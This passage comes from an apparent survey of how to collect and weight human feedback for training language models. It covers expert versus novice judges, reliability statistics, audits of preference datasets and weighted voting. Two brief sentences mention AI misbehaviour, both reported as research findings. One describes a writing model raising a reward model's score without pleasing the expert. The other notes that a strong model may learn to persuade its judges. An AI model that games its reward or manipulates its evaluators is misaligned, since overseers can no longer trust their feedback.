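With ordinary prompting, the two groups had opposite preferences. After the models' extra training, both groups favoured the AI text, general readers by a wider margin. Before that training, the more strongly an AI detector flagged an excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it, while the detector's score made little difference to general readers. Stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, explained about 16% of that effect. The models date from 2024, so the first row probably understates how well current models would do with trained writers.

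The 28 writers and 131 lay judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) also gave different reasons for their judgements. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar split across five data sets containing 1,471 stories. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and swings in emotion, and trained a separate model for each of 101 readers to predict which stories that reader preferred. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly novices, cared about readability and rich language, and the other, mostly experts, cared about themes, rhetorical variety and how emotions develop. Each data set drew its readers from a single background,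 so novices and experts judged different stories on different scales, and some of the split may come from the stories.

### Telling a mistake from a taste

Marco and colleagues assume that differences between readers are meaningful rather than noise. Their clusters show that the differences are systematic, but systematic differences can still be mistakes, since people who share a false belief about antibiotics would also form a cluster.

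The experts in the writing experiment agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. They could have been recognising real differences in quality, or they could have learned the same taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl, who describes American writing programmes moving from the slogan "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the decades after. If the standards programmes teach can change like that, agreement among their students is weak evidence that general readers are wrong.

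A more useful test is whether novices change their minds when they learn what the expert knows. Suppose 70 of 100 novices prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose. After a developer shows them the drug's official leaflet, 20 still do. The 50 who switched had been making a mistake by their own standards. Suppose instead that 62 of 100 readers prefer a passage full of clichés, and 58 still do after an editor marks every cliché. That preference is mostly taste, and a developer building a product for those readers has little reason to override it. As with comparisons between settings, the developer also needs a baseline group that judges twice without new information.

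This test has two gaps. First, novices may not understand the information, so if they stick with a wrong dose, the leaflet still counts for more than their choice. Second, some preferences change only with time. A reader may enjoy clichés in a 450-word excerpt but be sick of them by the third chapter, and a study of short excerpts can't detect that change.

### What novices miss and what helps them

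Novices often don't know which details matter. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote from memory to ask a legal assistant for advice. The two groups' messages were about the same length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key, and the others 68.1%. The experiment tested how people ask for advice, not how they judge it, but someone who leaves out a crucial fact is unlikely to mark an answer down for failing to ask about it.

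When novices can't check the substance, they have to rely on how an answer looks and sounds, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did with the broken web links. Confident wording may sway them too. *But it sounded confident* lists overconfident replies among the dangers of medical chatbots, since people may act on them without consulting a professional.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes a good way to measure what novices miss. Clinically trained raters first mark which emotional-support replies contain certain behaviours, and then 94 lay raters look for the same behaviours. The paper reports the share of real cases that the lay majority catches and the share of clean replies that it correctly passes. Suppose experts find a problem in 20 of 60 replies, and novices catch 8 of those and wrongly flag 2 of the other 40. The novices have missed 60% of the problems, even though they are right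 about 46 of the 60 replies, or 77%. Nobody should use them to screen for that problem without help.

Helping annotators can make a large difference. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of having people check preference data before training a reward model on it. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of comparisons. The starting model averaged 71.0 across a range of tests.

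| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that item | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code, but they couldn't leave the decision to the AI. The three sets of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the small gain from guidelines alone is uncertain, while the gain from the full protocol is clearly larger. The experiment shows that tools improve human judgments, but the paper's main account doesn't give the annotators' qualifications, so we can't tell whether a novice with tools matches an expert.

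Tools also have a drawback, since crowdworkers drift toward labels an AI shows them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* encouraged its annotators to search the internet but banned them from using language models. A reasonable compromise is to let an AI find sources and run code, but keep its verdict hidden at first, as in *WhoSaidIt*.

### When a language model plays the judge

Human feedback is slow to collect, so some researchers simulate it with a language model. Two such experiments seem directly relevant to the choice between experts and novices, but using simulated feedback limits what they can show.

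*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* compares feedback in the style of an ordinary user with feedback in the style of a professional reviewer. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment on each answer. A user-style comment might say that the answer looks right and is easy to follow, while a reviewer-style comment might mention clear and logically sound reasoning. A small model averaged 27.0% on a set of mathematics tests before training, 32.8% after training on user-style comments, and 35.3% after training on reviewer-style comments.

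The 2.5-point loss measures only the effect of vaguer wording, not the effect of using real novices. The same model wrote both comments in a single response, so both probably rest on the same reading of the answer. Real novices word their feedback more loosely than experts, but they also praise wrong answers, especially in mathematics, and the experiment doesn't reproduce that.

The second experiment tested a way to get more from an expert's time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety research. A cheap reward model scored the outputs during training. At intervals, an expert wrote detailed comments on fresh outputs, which the researchers used to update the reward model. They measured success as a share of the improvement gained when the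 expert scores every output.

For the stories, this method achieved all of the improvement with a third of the expert reviews, and about 80% of it with as few as a twentieth. For the research plans, it achieved all of the improvement with a tenth of the reviews. The written comments mattered, because a reward model that learned only from the expert's scores soon went wrong, as the writer found ways to raise the model's score without pleasing the expert.

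The experts, however, were two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Ye and Benton acknowledge that this simplifies real expert preferences. An AI expert never gets tired and always explains itself at length, while the human experts in MultiPref disagreed on half the pairs. Success also meant pleasing Claude, so the experiment can't show whether a novelist would like the stories. Nor can it show whether human comments would teach the reward model as efficiently. Even the version of the most successful method that needed the fewest reviews began with 3,000, which would take a person 1,000 hours at 20 minutes per story.

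Agreement between AI judges and human experts varies widely across studies. In *HealMed* (2026), medical experts and an AI judge scored the same 45 answers in each of three languages. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.65), but the AI judge relied more than the six medical experts on surface similarity to the reference answer and often missed errors they caught. AI judges and experts can also rank models differently. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), an AI judge scored Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly above OpenAI's 4.1 mini, but professional lawyers preferred 4.1 mini.

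AI judges may also resemble novices more than experts. Jha tested three on MultiPref, and each agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that these models may have been trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but hasn't tested this. If they were, replacing experts with one of these models would reintroduce novices' preferences without anyone having decided to use them.

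### What experts miss, and what they cost

Most answers are for people who aren't experts. The best way to find out whether patients understand a reply about a medicine is to have them read it and explain what they would do with the tablet that night. Asking them whether the reply was clear would show only whether they felt they understood it.

Sometimes a developer needs ordinary judgment. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have understood, and *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) considers whether language models could help judges estimate this. It uses questions that researchers had already put to both laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most of the models gave answers closer to the laypeople's. That is useful here, because a model that answered like an elite lawyer would not help judges check their assumptions about everyone else.

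Experts can also overlook things in their own field if the question is too broad. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) draws on 26,804 comparisons of medical answers, made by more than 736 clinicians who didn't know which model had written each answer. Clinicians also scored answers separately for accuracy and harmlessness. The paper concludes that overall preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is dangerous should ask clinicians that directly, rather than asking which answer is better.

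Outside their field, experts are novices too, as the ward nurse was about what people at home need to read.

Cost depends on how good the novices are. Suppose a lawyer costs $400 an hour and a crowdworker $15, and both take equally long over a judgment. The price of one lawyer then buys about 27 crowdworkers. If the lawyer is right 90% of the time and the crowdworkers judge independently, the comparison looks like this:

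| Each crowdworker is right | The majority of 27 is right | Better buy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 99% of the time | Crowdworkers |
| 60% of the time | 86% of the time | Lawyer, narrowly |
| 40% of the time | 14% of the time | Lawyer |

A developer should have experts and novices judge the same small sample before deciding whom to pay for the rest. A hundred items with known answers would be enough to tell the first row from the last, but not always from the middle one.

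### Which judge for which question

The hardest cases are when the model is better than the expert. An expert comparing two answers may then choose the one that resembles their own work over the better one. A strong model may also learn to persuade its judges, which a later section covers. In these cases, experts' overall preferences are the least useful feedback to collect, but experts can still check particular claims against sources, run tests, and supply facts the model doesn't have, such as how a ward handles standing orders.

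| Type of question | Whom to ask | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recognition, such as the emotion in a headline | Several novices, averaged | Check a sample against experts, and add judges where novices agree poorly with them |
| A fact that a search or a program can settle | Novices with tools, or software alone | Hide any AI verdict until the novice has answered |
| A fact that takes training to judge, such as whether a dose suits a patient | People with tested competence on that question | Collect two or more judgments, since experts often disagree |
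| Whether an answer is dangerous | Experts, plus people whom the answer could harm | Ask about harm separately from overall quality |
| Whether an ordinary reader understands it | The intended readers | Have them explain what they would do next |
| Style and literary quality | The intended audience | Record each judge's group, and don't treat experts' taste as the correct answer |
| What a community finds acceptable or reasonable | A representative sample | Give experts no extra votes |
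| A task on which the model outperforms the expert | Software and tests where they exist, then experts with tools and time | Ask for checks of specific claims, not for an overall preference |

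## Measuring how reliable the feedback is

A developer needs to check both the reliability and the validity of feedback, whoever gives it. Reliability is how consistent judgments are, whether between different judges or from one judge on different days. Validity is how well judgments measure what the developer wants to know. Judgments can be reliable without being valid, for example if confident writing misleads every annotator in the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that assertive wording distorts how many factual errors annotators think a text contains.

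### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it flatters judges when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each call 80% of a chatbot's outputs safe, and they agree on 80% of outputs. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "safe" 64% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

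$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Out of every 100 outputs, these raters agree that 70 are safe and 10 are unsafe. Each rater calls 20 outputs unsafe, but the other agrees on only half of them. For a developer who wants to catch unsafe outputs, the chance-corrected score of 0.375 is a fairer summary than the raw agreement of 80%.

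The gap between raw agreement and kappa is just as large in practice. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort medical grading criteria by type. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa (in a version for more than two judges) was about 0.43.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, which makes it hard to compare across data sets. Two raters who agree on 80% of outputs and each call half of them safe have a kappa of 0.6. In preference comparisons with the answers in random order, chance agreement is about 50%. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers to about 0.26. Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, so on a five-point scale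 a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions penalise large gaps more.

Krippendorff's alpha suits messier data, because it allows any number of judges, missing answers and ordered scales. It compares the disagreement between judges on the same item with the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pile:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

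By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. Alpha can also fall below zero. If one judge gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they differ on every reply. Two scores drawn at random from all their scores differ only about half the time, so alpha is about −1. A constant gap between judges can therefore make alpha negative even if they never rank two replies in opposite orders.

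The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual choice for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The judges term covers steady differences in leniency, and the error term covers everything else. By convention, an ICC under 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. A low ICC can come from similar items as well as from careless judges. If the judges and error terms add up to 0.25, the ICC is 0.80 when the items vary a lot (a variance of 1) and 0.29 when they are nearly alike (0.1). Judges of four strong chatbots may therefore have a low ICC simply because the replies are similar.

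### Asking the same judge again

None of these statistics shows how consistently each judge answers. To measure that, the developer has to ask the same person some questions twice. The result also gives a baseline for disagreement between people. Suppose judges change their answer 18% of the time when they see a comparison again. Two equally consistent judges with the same views would then also disagree about 18% of the time, and two with opposite views would disagree about 82% of the time. If two real judges disagree on 35% of comparisons, they probably hold opposite views on about 27% of them, since 0.73 × 0.18 + 0.27 × 0.82 is about 0.35.

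When people rate the same item twice, they may remember their first answer and so look more consistent than they are. After a longer gap, they may have changed their minds for good reasons. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals about three months after the first round. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. These percentages are all multiples of an eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a larger study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

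People's feedback can also change with the form of the question. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people's ratings of two answers conflicted with their direct ranking of the same answers in 60% of comparisons. Some of these conflicts may come from ties, since two answers can get the same rating but one has to come first in a ranking. Even so, a reward model can learn different preferences from the same people depending on whether the developer asks for ratings or rankings.

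A judge can also be consistently wrong. To detect this, developers mix in gold-standard items, questions with a known answer. These test validity as well as reliability, and they work well for facts. They fail when the supposed answer is wrong, as one of Snow and colleagues' expert labels was, and on matters of opinion, where they only measure agreement with whoever wrote the key. Easy items catch people who click at random but miss people who fall for subtle errors, so the set needs some hard items too.

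### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The most detailed recent test of expert reliability comes from mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 prompts that varied in clinical severity and in how directly the user described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each prompt, for a total of 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

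Reliability was poor even though the psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, discussing what each score meant, and comparing practice ratings on other examples.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
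| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Jafari and colleagues found that raters disagreed most on some of the gravest cases. They measured disagreement by how far scores typically lay from the average for the same reply. This distance was 0.60 points both for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and for those that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit disorder. The gap between the suicide and attention-deficit cases is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. It is better evidence that clear danger doesn't produce agreement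 than that danger causes much more disagreement.

The differences between raters were larger and more consistent. Rater A averaged 4.19 across all factors, Rater B 3.76 and Rater C 3.64. On boundaries, which concerns whether a reply makes its limitations clear, A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. This constant gap is a simpler explanation for the negative alpha on this factor than the one Jafari and colleagues give, which is that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. C's scores hardly varied, so they couldn't move against anyone else's.

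Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes helped explain the gaps between raters. Rater A checked whether each reply could hurt someone, and usually accepted replies that avoided active harm. Rater B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive someone away. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

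Jafari and colleagues conclude that further discussion couldn't settle this disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic about the boundaries factor. Whether a reply says it comes from an AI is a plain fact, and all three would almost certainly agree on it. They differ about whether every reply should say so, which is a question of policy. Splitting the factor in two would have replaced a useless average with a reliable measurement of whether replies say this and an explicit choice about whether they should.

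The harm scores are also hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. On the later reading, Rater C, who averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, rated nearly every reply close to the maximum for harm. If 5 means the least harm, C found the replies safer than the other two raters did and no longer looks like the strictest judge throughout.

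The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that person's scoring habits. The interviews came after the ratings, so the explanations may partly be rationalisations, as Lin and colleagues also suspect of their own questionnaires. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The scoring guide was new and each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so some of the low reliability may come from individuals who would have scored the same reply differently a week later. Jafari and colleagues fairly call their result an existence proof, because it shows that trained experts can disagree this much after careful preparation, but not how often they do. Disagreement also varied by model (GPT-5's replies divided the raters most on boundaries), so the same three people might be more reliable when rating another system.

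### Why adding raters doesn't settle it

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With the pooled value of 0.269, three raters reach a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, as in the table. Eight raters fall just short of 0.75, and nine reach 0.77. On boundaries, where *r* is 0.087, reaching 0.75 takes 32 psychiatrists per reply.

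This would be expensive, and a more serious problem is that the average would be hard to interpret. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a reply a 4 for boundaries, as A did, and half would give it a 2, as C did. A large panel's average would be near 3, and a second large panel would get about the same result. The average would be reliable, but no psychiatrist would give the reply that score. If two thirds of the profession shared A's view, the average for the same reply would be about 3.3. A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of how common each view is, but it doesn't settle which standard the chatbot should follow. Averaging works when raters share a standard and make independent errors, as Snow and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly did with headlines.

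### What audits of preference data find

Two audits have looked for the causes of unreliability in data that developers use for training. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined the public data from Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic. They chose eight reward models that scored high on a public test, had each one judge every pair of answers, and counted how many matched the human label. None did for 7.1% of the labels, and only one to three did for another 18.7%.

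A label that contradicts the reward models isn't necessarily wrong, since the models may share a bias. So the team drew 160 pairs and had three new annotators judge each one and explain their judgments. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, an option the original workers didn't have. The team then looked for the causes of two kinds of unreliable label.

| Cause | Label opposed by all eight models and by most annotators | Annotators disagreed with one another |
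|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | 64% | 2% |
| The question depends on the user's taste | 6% | 28% |
| Annotators used different criteria | 6% | 29% |
| Annotators set the bar at different heights | 6% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful, wrong or irrelevant | 18% | 4% |

One of the clear mistakes was on a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original worker had preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

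On the harmlessness data, the annotators agreed with each other more often than on the helpfulness data, but the reward models matched the human labels less often. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the annotators agreed that both responses were bad, which neither the reward models nor the original workers could indicate. Forcing judges to choose one response can therefore produce labels that look like noise, even when the judges would have agreed if they could call both bad.

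In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a data set in which three to five people score each answer for helpfulness. Annotators substantially disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and weighted kappa was 0.268 and 0.389 respectively. The researchers sorted a sample of the disagreements into ten causes, several of which could apply at once. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one model took 356 words to answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another took 53. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%.

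The two audits are consistent, because a label that everyone else rejects is usually a mistake, whereas a split among several people usually isn't. Training on majority votes ignores this difference. On pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, a reward model trained on majority votes still gave one answer a 66% chance of winning, and training on every individual vote lowered this only to 58%.

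Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot replies met particular medical criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, in sharp contrast to the three psychiatrists. Narrow yes-or-no questions probably leave less room for a personal standard than a score out of 5 for empathy.

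Other physicians had already marked which prompts lacked information and which raised questions that medicine hasn't settled. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of the cases where information was missing, 13.4% of those where only the medicine was unsettled, and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest remains unexplained, partly because no physician judged the same case twice.

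### Whether filtering removes noise or people

Some answers may reflect no opinion at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions again, which social scientists call non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that non-attitudes are common in feedback too. They used the PRISM data and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful an answer would be.

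Their test measures how often the same person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. A check in the appendix, which counts many more pairs from PRISM, gives 55%, so the true rate is uncertain. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

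They also found 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including a polite reply to "Hello" that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, views that a person forms on the spot. One reply declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. But PRISM participants scored several answers to the same prompt, so a greeting might deserve a lower score when it appeared beside a better one.

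Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of dropping inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. According to the paper, dropping the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

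The appendix counts 17 changed prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but it doesn't explain how these counts produce the 18.6% figure. If the figure combines both counts, filtering out the inconsistent people accounts for about 11 of the 18.6 percentage points.

Filtering by consistency may also remove careful annotators. Suppose one annotator scores everything about self-harm 90 and everything about privacy 20. Their scores don't vary within a theme, so they count as highly consistent. Within the self-harm theme, another annotator gives 20 to a question about which risky household objects to avoid and 90 to a request for instructions. This annotator pays closer attention to each prompt but looks less consistent, so the filter would drop them first. People who treat whole topics as dangerous would also tend to give higher harm scores,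 which fits the 13-point gap.

The developer can check whether a filter removes noisy annotators or people with a different opinion. Random scores on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so noisy annotators should score harmless prompts too high and dangerous prompts too low. If the removed annotators instead score both kinds lower than everyone else does, they are more permissive, and the filter has excluded their opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits barely predicted inconsistency, so filtering probably doesn't exclude a particular demographic group, though it can still exclude a viewpoint.

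They leave open whether filtering improves the trained model, but Yeh and colleagues report a gain from cleaning the Anthropic data with help from the reward models. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than or tied with one trained on the original data, though GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods. Developers can also keep inconsistent judgments but give them less weight, which is one approach to the problem in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026).

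### Separating error, ambiguity and principled disagreement

These results suggest a procedure that a developer could run on a sample of the data before training on all of it.

1. Mix gold-standard items and repeats into ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job.
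2. Give the sample to at least three people, and let them answer "both good", "both bad" or "it depends", with a reason.
3. Calculate agreement separately for each question, next to each judge's agreement with themselves. A pooled figure would hide a factor like boundaries.
4. Where judges split, supply the facts they say are missing and ask again. Ask a comparison group again without the new facts.
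5. Ask those who still differ what standard they are applying, then have each score the reply by the other's standard. If Rater A gives a 2 when applying Rater C's rule, the two see the reply the same way and differ only about the rule.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A judge misses gold-standard items or reverses many answers on repeats | Error | Correct the labels, and retrain the judge or stop asking them that kind of question |
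| Judges split, then agree once they have the missing fact | Ambiguity | Add the fact to the prompt and collect the judgments again |
| Judges repeat their own answers, know the same facts and state different standards | Principled disagreement | Record the split and the standards, and treat the choice between them as a policy decision |

Stated standards are useful here, but they don't fully describe how people judge. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small model imitate each of nine experts. Adding an expert's written criteria to a description of their background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. That is why the last step has judges apply a standard to a real reply rather than relying on their descriptions.

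Suppose three pharmacists compare the ward assistant's reply with and without the closing line "ask your doctor." Two keep the warning and one, who used to work on a ward, drops it. Each gives the same answer a week later, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The developer then shows them the doctor's order, and one of the two who kept the warning changes sides. That part of the split came from ambiguity in the prompt, which should have included the order. The other still wants the warning, because nurses sometimes misread orders and one more line takes little time to read. The two who would drop it understand this argument but expect staff to skip the line. This remaining disagreement is principled, so someone has to decide how much risk the ward should accept.

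## Giving weights to judgments of unequal quality

When judges disagree because some of them are wrong, a developer can correct the bad labels one at a time or give some judges more weight. Weighting takes less work, and for questions with a right answer, a formula gives the best weights. The formula depends on assumptions that often fail in practice and are easiest to see in its derivation.

### The best weight for a judge of known accuracy

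Suppose several judges say which of two answers is correct, and the developer has no earlier reason to favour either. Each judge is right with some known probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. When a judge picks A, that vote has probability *p* if A is correct and 1 − *p* if B is. The vote therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1−p), and a vote for B divides them by the same kind of factor. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

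$$\ln(\text{odds on A}) = \sum_{\text{voted A}} \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \; - \sum_{\text{voted B}} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The developer should choose A when this total is positive. The best rule is therefore a weighted majority vote in which each judge's weight is ln(p/(1−p)), as Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

| The judge is right | Weight | Unanimous novices (each right 65% of the time) needed to outvote the judge |
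|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 1 |
| 65% of the time | 0.62 | 2 |
| 80% of the time | 1.39 | 3 |
| 90% of the time | 2.20 | 4 |
| 99% of the time | 4.60 | 8 |

An expert who is right 90% of the time outweighs three novices who all disagree, with a combined weight of 1.86, but four such novices outweigh the expert, with 2.48. Both decisions are close, because the expert is right 58% of the time against three novices and 43% against four.

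With one such expert and three such novices, the expert decides every question, so the developer gains nothing by asking the novices. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* works out when following a single expert is the best rule and when a simple majority is. Adding a fourth novice raises the group's accuracy only from 90% to 90.4%. It takes 17 novices voting by simple majority to match the expert. If the expert joins those 17, the group is right about 92% of the time with equal votes and about 95% with the best weights.

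The developer has to estimate *p*, and small samples give unstable weights. A judge who gets 18 of 20 test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Accuracies within one standard error of that estimate give weights from 1.6 to 3.4. A judge who gets all 20 right would have an infinite weight and could never be outvoted. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every judge's record, which reduces this judge's weight to 3.04. A judge who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the answer they chose. This is mathematically correct, but the developer should first check whether the judge has misread the instructions.

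The rule also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If approving a dangerous dose is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the developer should accept an approval only if the total in its favour exceeds ln 9, or 2.20. One expert's approval would equal that threshold but not exceed it.

### What shared errors do to the weights

The calculation above assumes that novices make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they share a misconception that makes them all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, and that each is right 81% of the time on the rest. Each novice is still right 65% of the time overall, so testing them individually would show the same accuracy as before.

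The group is much less accurate, though. A majority of 17 novices is now right only about 80% of the time, and adding more novices can't improve on that. Four unanimous novices deserve a combined weight of 0.55, less than one novice deserves alone. If all 17 agree, they are probably wrong. Seventeen people who are each right 81% of the time will all be right only about 3% of the time, while the misconception makes them all wrong whenever it applies.

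Nitzan and Paroush's *The significance of independent decisions* extends the theory to votes that depend on one another, and gives an explicit best rule for a special class of total interdependence. A developer rarely knows the pattern of dependence well enough to use such a rule, but can check whether the votes are dependent. Two independent novices who are each right 65% of the time should miss the same question about 12% of the time. In the example, they do so about 23% of the time. A developer who finds a gap like that should stop adding similar novices and look for judges who learned the subject some other way.

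### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Test questions with known answers are expensive, and for many tasks there are few of them. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each judge's accuracy from the judgments alone, which works because accurate judges tend to agree with one another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies it to preference comparisons with three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The method goes like this:

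1. Guess the right label for each comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. For each judge, make a table of how often they give each label when the right one is "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". Someone who avoids taking sides will have high numbers in the "tie" column.
3. Work out how common each right label is overall.
4. Go back to each comparison and calculate the probability of each possible right label. This is its overall frequency multiplied by every judge's rate of giving the label they actually gave, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
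5. Rebuild the tables, counting each comparison fractionally. A comparison that is 70% likely to favour A counts as 0.7 of a case where A is better.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round fits the recorded judgments at least as well as the one before.

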